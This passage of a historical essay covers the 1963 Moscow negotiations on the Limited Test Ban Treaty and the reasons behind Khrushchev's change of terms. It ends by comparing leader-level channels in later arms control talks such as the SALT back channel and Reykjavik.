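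Harriman also returned to peaceful explosions on 22 July, with a weaker request. He had talked to Khrushchev the day before about Soviet plans for canals and for reversing the flow of a river, and he told Gromyko that the United States had considered a new canal across Panama. He wanted the record to show that a party could seek permission for peaceful explosions by proposing an amendment. Gromyko agreed but did not promise to approve one. They also agreed that amendments would need a simple majority that included all three original parties, so each of the three kept a veto.

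This trade also widened the ban. The Soviet draft had prohibited only weapon tests, so a country could have exploded a bomb in the open and claimed it was for engineering. Once the delegations had dropped the separate article on peaceful explosions, Washington wanted Article I to cover such explosions, so the article also bans "any other nuclear explosion", the phrase that later worried George Ball.

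### Underground tests and the preamble

Gromyko wanted the treaty to say that underground tests were still a matter for negotiation. Article I already prohibited underground explosions if their debris crossed a border. Gromyko argued that this created a special category, and that the text should make clear that a later comprehensive treaty would cover it too. According to the State Department, John McCone had urged his colleagues at the 21 July meeting in Washington to remove any reference to underground tests, and they agreed.

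Harriman therefore told Gromyko the next day that his government would rather express the idea in the preamble, where it would create no obligation. Gromyko said that they had already agreed on the preamble and that reopening it would only complicate matters. After a short recess, the Americans and British proposed a sentence for Article I, which the Soviet side accepted with small changes. The State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* notes that Harriman made the sentence subject to Washington's approval. The final treaty kept the sentence, which says that the rule on debris is "without prejudice" to a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, "including all such explosions underground". The preamble states only the general aim of ending all tests and does not mention underground tests by name.

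At the same session Gromyko noticed that the American wording did not clearly cover explosions in lakes and other inland waters. Harriman and Hailsham said their governments planned no such explosions, assumed that Moscow planned none either, and accepted the Soviet language.

The preamble's other disputed passage concerned general and complete disarmament, a long-standing Soviet slogan that both governments had endorsed in a statement of principles in 1961. Gromyko wanted to mention it, and Harriman was willing if the text also called for stronger institutions to keep the peace, since the 1961 statement had joined the two. Gromyko thought this turned a passing reference into a list of conditions. Harriman also wanted to delete the words "including nuclear weapons" after "all kinds of weapons", because they were redundant. The drafting committee took over the question on 17 July. The final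 text, printed by the American Presidency Project, mentions general and complete disarmament and keeps the redundant words, but omits the peacekeeping institutions. Harriman conceded these points for good reason, since a preamble imposes no obligations.

### France

After Khrushchev dropped France from the draft, the remaining question about France was what each government would say in public. On 16 July Gromyko said that if France kept testing, the Soviet government would have to examine the situation. On 22 July he added that it might issue a formal statement saying so before the treaty came into force. Harriman offered to insert a line expressing the hope that all countries would join, but Gromyko doubted it would be useful.

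In a cable of 18 July, published by the State Department, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China by getting as many other countries as possible to sign the treaty, which would be easier if France had joined. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had told him that "all 130 countries" should adhere, so that Africa and other poorer regions would put pressure on Beijing. Harriman still considered his theory too vague to affect his tactics. A few days later, at a Polish embassy reception, Gromyko's wife gave it some support when she told Kohler that Moscow needed the treaty in order to call the Chinese to account when they exploded their first bomb.

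Kennedy had to approach Charles de Gaulle, the French president, himself, because no one else could offer de Gaulle anything of value. He and his advisers worked on a letter that referred to possible American nuclear assistance. Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Paris, complained that the wording was fuzzy and that the French might later use it against Washington. Kennedy decided on 23 July to keep it vague, and Bohlen delivered the letter on the 25th. Kennedy also wanted Harriman to ask the Russians not to react if de Gaulle merely announced that he would not sign. If Moscow made a statement about France, Washington would have to make a similar one about China, according to the notes that the State Department prints with the minutes. De Gaulle rejected the treaty at his press conference on 29 July.

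### The non-aggression pact

Gromyko put more effort into the non-aggression pact than into any clause of the treaty. Under the Soviet draft, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact would promise not to attack one another. Khrushchev conceded on 15 July that this would yield little in practice but said it would bring "great moral satisfaction". The difficulty for the Western governments was that East Germany belonged to the Warsaw Pact and no NATO country recognised it. Khrushchev said that he was not trying to gain recognition this way and that lawyers could find a suitable form.

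On 17 July Harriman called the main articles of the Soviet draft pact constructive and proposed two additions. One, which Khrushchev had suggested two days earlier, would set up control posts to guard against surprise attack. The other would forbid interference with Western access to West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany. The Americans and British had agreed on this condition in London because the draft did not treat a blockade of the city as aggression. Gromyko said he was greatly disappointed. He argued that a clause on Berlin would raise the issues of the city's status, East German sovereignty and the peace treaty, and that the pact would be lost among them.

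The next day Gromyko demanded that the governments sign the pact and the test ban at the same time, according to the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*. Harriman said that he could not negotiate for the 13 other members of NATO. He added that the leaders had arranged a meeting about testing in their letters, and that he had first heard the pact linked to the test ban in Khrushchev's speech of 2 July. On the 19th Gromyko handed over a full draft of the test ban on the assumption that the governments would also agree on the pact, which he called the main difficulty.

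Hailsham tried to resolve the dispute through the communiqué, the joint statement that would accompany the treaty. On 22 July he offered a paragraph saying that the Western governments would consult their allies. Gromyko said it cast doubt even on whether the pact was worth discussing. The three principals then met without their advisers, and Harriman described the meeting in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*. Gromyko asked the two envoys for their own governments' views. Hailsham said Britain would favour an arrangement if it could resolve certain difficulties, but he did not want to say so in a communiqué. Harriman was more guarded, and cited French and German concerns. Both envoys argued that a test ban would make the allies easier to persuade and that a delay would make them suspicious.

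Gromyko said he would report the position to his government once the treaty text was complete, and that he did not know what it would decide. The following afternoon, after Harriman and Hailsham repeated that they would consult their allies and seek an understanding, he announced that his government would not make either agreement depend on the other. Harriman's *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23* does not mention Khrushchev's part in this, but Gromyko could hardly have dropped a demand from one of Khrushchev's speeches without asking him.

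Only the wording of one sentence remained to be settled. Gromyko offered a revised version of Hailsham's paragraph, but Kennedy insisted on American wording because he did not want to appear committed to achieving a pact. In the final communiqué, the three governments agreed to inform their allies of the talks and to consult them about taking the subject further, "with the purpose of achieving agreement" that would suit everyone involved. Both sides could accept this because Harriman had promised only consultations and Gromyko had secured the words "achieving agreement", but no pact followed.

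Gromyko may never have expected more than the sentence and may have kept up the demand to improve its wording. Harriman took the threat seriously on the night of 17 July, when he warned Washington that Moscow might hold up the test ban to get the pact. But his first impression after meeting Khrushchev turned out to be right, and the week of argument moved neither side very far from it.

### Accession by unrecognised governments

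With the text nearly complete, the talks almost stalled over who could join. The treaty was to be open to every state, and a state would join by depositing a formal document with a designated government. Gromyko had suggested Moscow. Harriman preferred the United Nations, a neutral country or all three original parties, and the delegations chose the three original parties. This helped with governments that only one side recognised, since East Germany could deposit its document in Moscow without sending anything to Washington. However, the arrangement left open whether the other two original parties had to accept that document.

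China was the hardest case. Washington recognised Chiang Kai-shek's government, which had held only Taiwan and some smaller islands since losing the civil war, while Moscow recognised the Communist government in Beijing. On 24 July Gromyko objected to letting Chiang's government join, which alarmed officials in Washington. The next morning Harriman sent Gromyko a letter describing how unrecognised governments could join. That afternoon Gromyko handed him a reply saying that the Soviet Union refused to treat Chiang's government as existing.

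Harriman asked for a private talk. In *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25*, he reports telling Gromyko that having such a letter would make his position in the Senate impossible, because Chiang had strong supporters there, and that he would have to answer with a similar letter about Beijing. Gromyko said he would withdraw his letter if Harriman withdrew his, and both men did.

They then settled the matter orally. If Chiang sent his document to Moscow, the Soviet government would refuse it. If Washington accepted one from him, Moscow would regard this as unlawful but would make no statement at the time, and it recognised that the United States had the right to treat other governments the same way. Harriman wanted to describe the understanding to senators without naming anyone, and Gromyko let him say "x", while pointing out that they both knew who x was. When Harriman referred to the "regimes"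 that Moscow did not recognise, Gromyko replied that the Soviet side was more reasonable and used the singular.

Hailsham was angry because Harriman had not shown him the letter until after delivering it, and it could now delay the initialling by another day. He told both men that his government liked to be consulted and that he wanted nothing to do with any letters or drafts. Harriman admitted the omission and blamed the lack of time. This was the sharpest dispute between the two Western envoys. It was more about manners than substance, since Hailsham had suggested ways to make the American idea work earlier in the meeting. Macmillan had instructed Hailsham to support Harriman, which removed most other reasons to quarrel.

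In the same conversation Harriman raised the question of whether the treaty restricted the use of nuclear weapons in wartime, which his delegation had wanted to leave alone. Fisher, McNaughton and a British lawyer had concluded that Article I did not apply to hostilities. But Rusk had sent a second telegram, printed by the U.S. Department of State, telling Harriman to mention the point casually and to postpone the initialling if Gromyko disagreed. Harriman told Gromyko that the treaty would not limit the use of weapons in self-defence. Gromyko "looked baffled" and replied that the treaty was about tests.

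Kaysen then telephoned Bundy to clear the understanding on accession. The line was so poor that Bundy had to repeat the terms as he heard them. The State Department's *Telephone Conversation between Bundy and Kaysen, July 25* shows Bundy asking Kaysen to hold while he obtained approval, then returning to say "Go ahead". The private meeting had started after 4.30 p.m. Harriman, Gromyko and Hailsham initialled the treaty at 7.15 p.m., according to Realtime1960s' *Agreement reached on nuclear test ban*.

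### Harriman's last talk with Khrushchev

When Khrushchev received Harriman again on 26 July, he crossed his office with outstretched arms and praised Kennedy's June speech. In a public statement that day, he called the treaty an event of great international importance but warned that it would not end the arms race and that peace required the non-aggression pact (Realtime1960s, *Khrushchev sees possible end to Cold War*).

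Khrushchev gave Harriman a letter for Kennedy that made the same case. He wrote that the two sides had agreed to continue discussing the pact "with the purpose of achieving agreement". This overstated the communiqué, in which the Western governments had agreed only to consult their allies about continuing. Khrushchev hoped to discuss the pact with Rusk, who was coming to Moscow to sign the treaty, and he added that Harriman had proved worthy of Kennedy's recommendation, according to the State Department's copy of the letter.

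Khrushchev's letter also mentioned "other possible steps" that he had raised with Harriman. On 15 July he had proposed freezing military budgets at their 1963 level, placing control posts at railway junctions, ports and airfields, and agreeing on the balance of forces in the two Germanys. He would not allow control posts at missile bases, which he said were a matter for disarmament. He said that if governments cut military spending, he might use the Soviet savings to place orders in the West. Harriman asked what cuts he had in mind, and Khrushchev said he had no specific proposals. None of these ideas reached the drafting committee. The communiqué covers them in one sentence about "a brief exchange of views" on other measures, and Gromyko had said on the 23rd that he could accept that paragraph with or without more detail.

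Harriman had no more success with his own subject, an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, although in London he and the British had placed it ahead of the pact. Khrushchev said on 15 July that he was prepared to discuss it on the basis of the known Soviet position, then showed no interest. If Harriman pressed him, the Soviet side would probably bring up the planned NATO nuclear force and American weapons in Europe, and Harriman would have to retreat. So on 18 July he decided to play the subject down and to ask Hailsham to do the same. Khrushchev had suggested on the first day that Harriman take his questions about China to Beijing, if he could get a visa. Harriman kept raising China with the Soviet side, but had made no progress by 18 July.

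## How much of the speed came from the leaders' contacts

Harriman could finish in ten days because Khrushchev had already given up the condition that blocked a limited ban the year before. In September 1962, Khrushchev was willing to leave underground tests out of a treaty only if the nuclear powers also suspended them for a time. He did not ask for this in his East Berlin offer of 2 July 1963, as the Office of the Historian prints it. Of the 101 days between the April letter and the initialling, 78 passed before Khrushchev made that offer, and the three governments acted on his decision in the remaining 23.

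The leaders' contacts help explain the speed only if they shortened at least one of those periods. This is hardest to show for the 78 days, because Khrushchev had several reasons to change his mind that summer, and most of them had little to do with Kennedy's letters.

### The draft that Moscow refused in August 1962

The United States and Britain had drafted a treaty banning nuclear tests in three environments eleven months before the envoys initialled one. On 27 August 1962, Arthur Dean and Joseph Godber, a British Foreign Office minister, put two drafts before the disarmament committee in Geneva. One banned all tests and required inspections. The other, four pages long according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Draft treaty* (1962), banned tests only in the three environments and required no inspections. Kennedy and Macmillan appealed to Moscow that day to accept at least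 the limited ban. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet delegate, attacked both drafts the same day, according to The Press' *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals* (1962).

The three delegations met in private the next afternoon. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962), Dean argued that a limited treaty would slow weapons development and end the pollution of the air. He also thought it would discourage new nuclear powers, since no existing nuclear power had conducted its first test underground. He expected the negotiation to be short.

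Kuznetsov answered that a treaty outlawing three kinds of test would make the fourth, underground testing, legal, and he quoted Dean to support his objection. Eleven days earlier, while arguing for inspections, Dean had told the committee that a country could use small underground explosions to develop tactical weapons, improve the triggers of larger bombs, measure the effects of blast and radiation, and perhaps build a fusion weapon that needed no fission trigger. Kuznetsov concluded that the Western governments wanted to keep improving their own weapons while restricting the Soviet Union. He had a point, because the Americans had been testing underground since 1957 and the Soviet Union had barely begun.

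Godber thought this pedantic. He compared the test environments to four unmarried mothers, three of whom could marry while the search for the fourth child's father continued. Kuznetsov replied that the analogy might be useful to him for other purposes. The Press' *Test-Ban Target* (1962) reported that Kuznetsov completed his rejection on 29 August and proposed that all testing end by 1 January 1963.

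A month later Khrushchev softened this position in private. Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, offered to sign a three-environment treaty if the nuclear powers refrained from underground tests while they negotiated about them, for a suggested limit of five years. If that period passed without agreement and the Americans insisted on resuming underground tests, the Soviet Union would consider itself free to test in the atmosphere again. Kennedy replied that he could not justify sending the Senate a treaty that the parties would discard if talks on underground testing failed. The two leaders now agreed on which tests to ban by treaty, but not on what each side could do underground during the talks.

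Having a text was therefore not enough, but the draft did save time later. Several of its main provisions survived into the final treaty, including the three environments, the ban on helping other countries test, and the rule that underground explosions must not spread debris abroad. The negotiators replaced its cumbersome withdrawal procedure, which required a government to ask for a conference and explain itself there first. Khrushchev brought a short draft of his own on 15 July, so the envoys would have had something to work from anyway. The Western text probably saved them a few days in Moscow. It may have saved more time in Washington, where the agencies had cleared it in 1962, before the Joint Chiefs turned against it.

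### Letters without results

The private correspondence had also failed to produce a treaty. When Khrushchev offered two or three inspections in December 1962, he and Kennedy had been writing to each other for almost fifteen months and had just used letters to end the Cuban missile crisis. Their go-betweens were mostly the same people as in the following summer. Yet the test ban talks that followed collapsed within six weeks of his offer, and the leaders were still dealing with the misunderstanding over inspections in the spring.

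The Arms Control Association writes that the two sides made little progress until Khrushchev accepted the April proposal to send senior representatives. The chronology is correct, but Khrushchev spent much of his letters of 8 May and 8 June arguing against inspection, so he had not yet decided to accept the Western terms when he agreed to receive the envoys.

Even after the East Berlin speech, the Western governments were unsure that Khrushchev had dropped his demand for an underground moratorium. On 12 July, Harriman (1963) reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department* that Macmillan would instruct Hailsham to support the American refusal of any such moratorium. Harriman and Macmillan would hardly have prepared for this demand if the private letters had settled the matter. They could be sure of Khrushchev's terms only after he received the envoys three days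 later.

### How the Soviet terms changed

Khrushchev had several chances before July 1963 to accept a test ban without international inspection. He first refused in September 1961, for reasons that had little to do with testing. According to Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, a summary of that day's news, he insisted that the West accept his proposals for a German peace treaty and complete disarmament. His terms became easier to accept after that.

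| Date | Soviet terms for a limited ban | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 1961 | A German peace treaty and complete disarmament | Soviet tests had just resumed |
| 29 August 1962 | An end to underground tests as well | Soviet and American test series unfinished |
| 28 September 1962 | A suspension of underground tests, for up to five years | Both series unfinished; Cuban crisis less than three weeks away |
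| 2 July 1963 | No suspension; an ambiguous link to a non-aggression pact | Both series over; Chinese delegation due in three days |
| 23 July 1963 | No link to the pact | Talks with the Chinese had ended on 20 July |

The Western terms for a limited ban hardly changed between August 1962 and July 1963, so any explanation of the agreement's timing must account for a change in the Soviet position.

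The common view is that the negotiators succeeded because they left out underground tests. This explains well why the talks were short once they began, but not why Khrushchev accepted a ban that allowed underground tests in 1963. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* points out that leaving them out removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. But the Western powers had long favoured such a ban as an alternative to a comprehensive treaty (ADST, 2016), and Khrushchev could have had one in 1962 if he had accepted American underground testing.

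### The missile crisis and the end of the test series

The Foreign Service Journal (2020) calls the Cuban missile crisis the first impetus for true nuclear arms control, because it deeply shook the leaders on both sides. Their letters at the end of the crisis give this view some support. Khrushchev asked Kennedy to keep exchanging views on banning nuclear weapons and on general disarmament, and Kennedy mentioned the test ban in his reply of 28 October 1962 (U.S. Department of State).

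The Cuban missile crisis explains the renewed effort of December 1962 better than it explains the success of July 1963. Khrushchev offered inspections 52 days after the crisis, but that offer was for a comprehensive ban and led nowhere. He did not propose the limited ban until more than eight months after the crisis, and he and Kennedy had come close to agreeing on one before the crisis began. If fear of another crisis had produced the treaty, one would expect that proposal to have come sooner. The memory of the crisis may still have made both men more willing to keep trying.

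The unfinished test series better explain why no treaty was agreed in 1962. According to Kimball and Boese, the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests that year. Dean complained in Geneva that the Soviet Union had already fired at least eight in its new series, several with yields of tens of megatons. The Americans had not finished their series either. On 6 September the National Security Council considered the results of the American programme so far and the tests proposed for the rest of it, according to the Office of the Historian's *September 1962*. Dean wanted a cut-off date in the treaty that took account of each side's security concerns, which would have allowed time to complete a series. Kuznetsov's date of 1 January would also have given the Soviet side time to finish.

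Both governments had finished their 1962 tests by the new year, so if unfinished tests had been the main obstacle, they could have signed a limited ban in January 1963. Instead, they spent that month arguing about inspections for a comprehensive ban, and Washington still expected testing in the atmosphere to resume. The end of the 1962 tests made it easier for Khrushchev and Kennedy to agree to stop testing, but it doesn't explain why they agreed in July.

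### The break with China

The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing comes closest to explaining the treaty's timing. While Khrushchev still hoped to repair relations with China, a treaty with Washington would have made that harder, because the Chinese were working on a bomb and would take a test ban as an attempt to stop them. Once he expected the quarrel to continue whatever he did, this mattered less. A popular treaty would then help him against Beijing, since Communist parties and newly independent countries would have to choose between supporting it and defending Chinese tests.

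If this account is right, Khrushchev would have moved toward a test ban when he gave up on reconciliation with China, and the events of summer 1963 fit that. The Chinese letter attacking Soviet policy and Khrushchev's remark to the Belgian foreign minister about a partial ban both date from about 14 June. He made his public offer three days before the Chinese delegation was due. Gromyko stopped linking the test ban to a non-aggression pact three days after the talks with the Chinese ended, though that timing may be a coincidence, since he had also been arguing with Harriman about the pact for a week by then.

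In a cable of 18 July, quoted by the U.S. Department of State, Harriman called the battle with the Chinese Communists Khrushchev's "first preoccupation". China's later reaction shows what Khrushchev might have feared. The National Interest's *The Strange Story of Russia and China's 1960s Nuclear Weapons Break-Up* reports that in early August the CIA told Kennedy that the People's Daily was calling the treaty a "U.S.-Soviet alliance against China pure and simple".

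This explanation has two weaknesses. Harriman was guessing at Khrushchev's motives, and the quarrel was already several years old by 1963 and had not prevented the Soviet refusal of August 1962. Supporters of the explanation therefore have to show that Khrushchev's expectations changed during the spring. The Chinese letter makes this likely, but it dates from the same week as his remark to the Belgian minister, so it may have confirmed a decision he had already made.

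Historians also disagree about whether Kennedy used the treaty to drive the Soviet Union and China apart. Wang (2020) argues that the administration wanted to exploit their split more than to worsen it, though it took care to avoid a reconciliation. If so, Kennedy benefited from an opportunity he hadn't created, because he had arranged a mission to Moscow before it arose.

### Trachtenberg and the German question

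The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* that the Cold War was more than a contest between two superpowers, because both could live with a divided Europe. The danger came from Germany, above all from the possibility that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons. He suggests that this fear led Khrushchev to start the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961, according to a note in *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War* (2007). The test ban was part of a broader settlement in which West Germany stayed non-nuclear, American troops remained in the country, and Moscow stopped threatening West Berlin.

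A test ban could contribute to this settlement because West Germany, by signing, would give up the kind of first test that every nuclear power had made so far. West Germany signed in August 1963. Its government had been unhappy about the negotiations, though Time's *Cold War* reported a different worry, that the test ban and a non-aggression agreement would together raise East Germany's standing.

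If Trachtenberg is right, Khrushchev should have become easier to deal with on testing as the pressure over Berlin eased. He did, but slowly. In September 1961 he wanted a German peace treaty first. A year later he told Kennedy he had put the German problem "on ice" until after the American congressional elections, and he discussed the test ban separately. In July 1963 he still listed the peace treaty among his aims but did not hold up the test ban for it.

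Trachtenberg's argument gives a good reason why Khrushchev wanted the treaty, but the German question was moving too slowly to explain why he wanted it in July 1963. The nuclear part of that question was still unsettled. Washington was promoting a plan for a joint NATO nuclear force, which Kennedy and Bundy regarded as the least unattractive way to keep West Germany from getting its own bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes the plan as anathema to Moscow and dates the agreement on nuclear sharing to talks between 1964 and 1966. If Khrushchev had needed an answer on the German bomb before accepting a test ban, he would have had to wait for those talks.

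### What Thompson may have told Dobrynin

The best evidence that private contacts helped change Khrushchev's mind is the approach to Dobrynin that W.Y.S. describes. Besides making their argument about the spread of nuclear weapons, Thompson and Rusk had apparently told Dobrynin that the United States was ahead in tactical nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union could catch up under an atmospheric treaty, since it could still test underground. This answered Kuznetsov's complaint of the previous August, which had treated underground testing as an American advantage.

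W.Y.S. could not establish whether Thompson also offered American restraint in underground testing. If he did, he gave Khrushchev part of the moratorium that Kennedy had refused to put in writing in October 1962. Khrushchev could then have dropped the moratorium from his public terms and still received part of it. Kennedy would have had nothing to explain to the Senate, because the understanding would not have appeared in the treaty.

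Even if Thompson made the offer, Khrushchev might not have relied on a spoken assurance, since he had insisted in his September 1962 letter that the earlier moratorium had never been a binding agreement. The possible offer still matters for judging the leaders' contacts, because a delegate at Geneva could not have made it on the record. If Soviet documents show that Dobrynin reported it and that Khrushchev took it seriously, the case for private diplomacy will be much stronger.

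### What historians have concluded

Participants and historians disagree partly over whether to begin the story with the leaders' relationship or with Soviet policy. Glenn Seaborg, who drew on Harriman's records, begins with the relationship. His *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the Test Ban* describes trust growing gradually from the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis. But trust did not grow steadily. In the following months Khrushchev came to believe that the Americans had misled him about inspections, and in June Washington was still watching for secret Soviet tests. The trust Seaborg describes may have been mostly each side's belief that the other had its own reasons to want a treaty.

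*Kennedy, Macmillan and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1961-63* (Oliver, 1997) gives more attention to London. The publisher's summary credits the two Western leaders with "imaginative diplomacy" despite tensions caused by their different domestic pressures. That phrase fairly describes their joint letter and decision to send envoys, but it does less to explain why the Soviets changed their terms, since Kennedy and Macmillan had been offering much the same limited treaty since the previous August. *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough* (Pietrobon, 2016) extends the credit, as its title indicates, to the unofficial diplomacy of a private citizen, the editor Norman Cousins. His efforts are harder to connect to the timing, because he saw Khrushchev in April and the Soviet terms changed in the summer.

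In *Khrushchev's Cold War* (2006), which draws on records of the Soviet leadership, Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali emphasise Khrushchev's own strategy. They argue that he wanted a settlement that would let him spend less on weapons, and that he alternated between threats and offers to get it. On this view, he used letters and envoys when they suited him, and his situation at home and in the Communist world led to the July offer.

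Mastny (2008) asks, in the subtitle of *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente, a wider easing of tension. The question is a useful check on claims for personal diplomacy. In July 1963 the leaders had the same letters, envoys and goodwill available for the non-aggression pact, limits on military budgets and an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but they concluded none of these that summer. Direct contact produced a quick result only on the test ban, where the Soviet terms had already come close to the Western ones.

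### Taking the contacts away

If Khrushchev had made the same offer on 2 July but nobody had arranged a mission to Moscow, the subject would have gone to Geneva, where Tsarapkin and his Western colleagues would have negotiated under instructions from their capitals. Delegates there needed eleven weeks for the hotline memorandum, which gives a rough idea of how long they might have taken. Harriman, Hailsham and Gromyko finished just over three weeks after the East Berlin speech. By that comparison, the mission saved about two months.

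The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The hotline required no ratification and no difficult concessions, so a test ban negotiated at Geneva would probably have taken longer. But delegates there had been discussing the three-environment draft for almost a year, and a firm order from Khrushchev might have made Tsarapkin move quickly. A delay would have given the Joint Chiefs more time to organise against the treaty. Two extra months would have moved the Senate vote from 24 September to late November, close to the date of Kennedy's assassination, and it is impossible to know how the Senate would have voted then.

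Harriman had no authority to accept a moratorium, and Macmillan had promised to support him in refusing one. If Khrushchev had still insisted on a moratorium during the mission, Harriman would probably have come home with a proposal for more talks, however well the two men got on and however quickly Kennedy answered Harriman's cables.

The leaders' contacts therefore account for most of the speed of the 23 days and for a smaller, uncertain part of what happened in the 78 days before. Kennedy and Macmillan had arranged talks in Moscow before they knew they would need them, so when Khrushchev made his offer, people with authority to accept it were already due to arrive two weeks later. Kennedy's speech made it easier for Khrushchev to present an agreement with Washington as worthwhile, and Thompson may have eased his objection to American underground tests. But Khrushchev himself decided to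 drop that objection, and his quarrel with China is the most likely reason for the timing.

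## Leader channels in other arms control negotiations

The Harriman mission succeeded, and people tend to remember successes, so it is weak evidence of how contacts between leaders usually turn out. American and Soviet leaders also dealt with each other directly on arms control at Vienna in 1961, through a back channel in 1971 and 1972, at Reykjavik in 1986, and by telephone and television in 1991.

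| Case | Start of the leaders' contact | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | Meeting of 3–4 June 1961 | Nothing on testing; limited test ban initialled 25 July 1963 | Almost 26 months |
| SALT back channel | Kissinger's offer of 9 January 1971 | Outline announced 20 May 1971; agreements signed 26 May 1972 | 131 days; 503 days |
| Reykjavik | Meeting of 11–12 October 1986 | No agreement; treaty on intermediate-range missiles signed 8 December 1987 | 422 days |
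| Tactical weapons | Bush's request for proposals, 5 September 1991 | Matching announcements on 27 September and 5 October 1991 | 30 days |

### Vienna, June 1961

Kennedy and Khrushchev had not yet begun their private correspondence when they met in Vienna. A 1983 study by State Department historians, in the Reagan Library's *Important History Pre-1987*, describes the American preparations. Kennedy wanted above all to show Khrushchev that he was tough, especially over Berlin. He read the records of earlier official conversations with Khrushchev and an 11-page paper on the man's character. For domestic reasons he also wanted to announce subjects on which some progress seemed possible, and the test ban was the obvious one.

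Kennedy and Khrushchev discussed the test ban on the second morning of their Vienna summit, in an exchange their delegates at Geneva could have had. Khrushchev repeated the demand the Soviets had made in March for a three-member council to supervise the treaty. Kennedy answered that the Senate would reject any ban without nearly foolproof controls, because the United States conducted its business in the open. Khrushchev asked whether Allen Dulles, the CIA director, wasn't secret, and Kennedy said he wished that were so. Khrushchev then offered to drop the council if Kennedy would tie the ban to complete disarmament. Kennedy refused, unless the two sides could agree on disarmament quickly.

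The formal talks were worse off after the meeting. Kennedy told congressional leaders that the Soviets had lost interest in a test ban. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the question was now how to break off the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". A note on disarmament policy from the same month, also published by the Office of the Historian, says that Arthur Dean had little left to do in Geneva and that newspapers were starting to mock the exercise. Khrushchev had hardened his terms before Vienna, so the summit probably revealed the deadlock more than it caused it.

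Nobody is sure what impression Kennedy and Khrushchev made on each other. Kennedy told James Reston of the *New York Times* that the meeting had been the "roughest thing in my life" and that Khrushchev thought him inexperienced. One of Kennedy's aides later claimed that the president had deliberately given Reston a grim account to prepare the public for higher military spending.

Vienna was typical of summits of its time. The Reagan Library study covers five American-Soviet summits between 1955 and 1967, and leaders discussed arms control at all five without reaching any agreement on it. Secrecy and personal access did not help. At Geneva in 1955, Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each side would photograph the other's territory from the air. A few advisers had concealed the proposal from his allies and most of the State Department. The Soviet delegation objected that it would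 legitimise spying. At Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, Lyndon Johnson wanted to announce talks on missile defences the same day, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had come to discuss the Middle East and Vietnam.

### Kissinger, Dobrynin and the SALT agreements

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and had stalled by the end of 1970. The Soviet delegation wanted a treaty covering only anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. The Americans wanted to limit offensive missiles as well. Richard Nixon's White House was in a hurry, partly because Congress might stop funding the American ABM programme, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press).

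Nixon and Henry Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, turned to Anatoly Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador in Washington. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger offered him a separate ABM agreement if Moscow would also freeze its land-based missiles. The two governments announced an understanding along these lines on 20 May. Moscow gave up its demand for a treaty on defences alone and stopped asking to count American aircraft stationed near Soviet territory. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* explains that Moscow could make these concessions because the limits on offensive weapons would be narrow and temporary.

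Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, knew nothing about the offer. In May his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, took him on a boat trip and discussed an American proposal that Smith had never made. According to a transcript printed by the U.S. Department of State, Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin to complain that "our channel is not working properly". Kissinger finally explained the history to Smith over breakfast on 19 May, the day before the announcement. Smith wrote in his note of the breakfast, published by the Office of the Historian, that he was unclear whether Kissinger or Dobrynin had started the exchange. Harriman had also worked with very few officials behind him, but he had his terms from the president, whereas Smith had spent four months defending a position that Kissinger had already offered to change.

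The understanding did not settle whether the freeze covered missiles on submarines. Kissinger's National Security Council staff maintained in their paper that he had "signaled" to Dobrynin that American proposals would probably include submarine missiles. The Soviets preferred to freeze only land-based missiles, and the staff themselves called the next eleven months a new impasse. Kissinger went secretly to Moscow in April 1972 to break it.

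Five days before the signing, the two sides were still arguing about how many modern submarines the Soviet Union already had. Moscow had to retire older launchers to build up to the ceiling of 62, and a higher starting count meant retiring fewer. The Soviet side proposed 48. Kissinger (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Smith that the figure should be about 41 to 43 and that some older submarines had to be retired for the sake of Congress. The final agreement also let the United States replace 54 old land-based launchers with submarine launchers, for a total of 710, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

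The State Department's Office of the Historian calls the back channel "key to making progress" on SALT and other disputes in one volume description. In the companion volume on SALT, it describes the messages between Smith and Kissinger as often showing "a dialogue of miscommunication". Both descriptions are fair. Kissinger and Dobrynin settled in 131 days a question that had occupied the delegations for over a year, but their governments then needed 372 more days to finish the agreements. If Smith had known of the offer, he could have asked in the spring of 1971 whether it included submarines, but someone on his staff might have leaked it.

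### Reykjavik, October 1986

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, came closer than any of their predecessors to a sweeping nuclear arms agreement when they met in Iceland in 1986, but they left without one. Both governments had prepared for the meeting, though it looked improvised. In January of that year, Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials took this for propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, and his government debated it seriously and consulted allies, according to documents described by the National Security Archive (2016). James Goodby, who had drafted the joint letter to Khrushchev in 1963, wrote that the two leaders seriously discussed eliminating all their ballistic missiles (The Reagan Vision, *Other Reykjavik Resources*).

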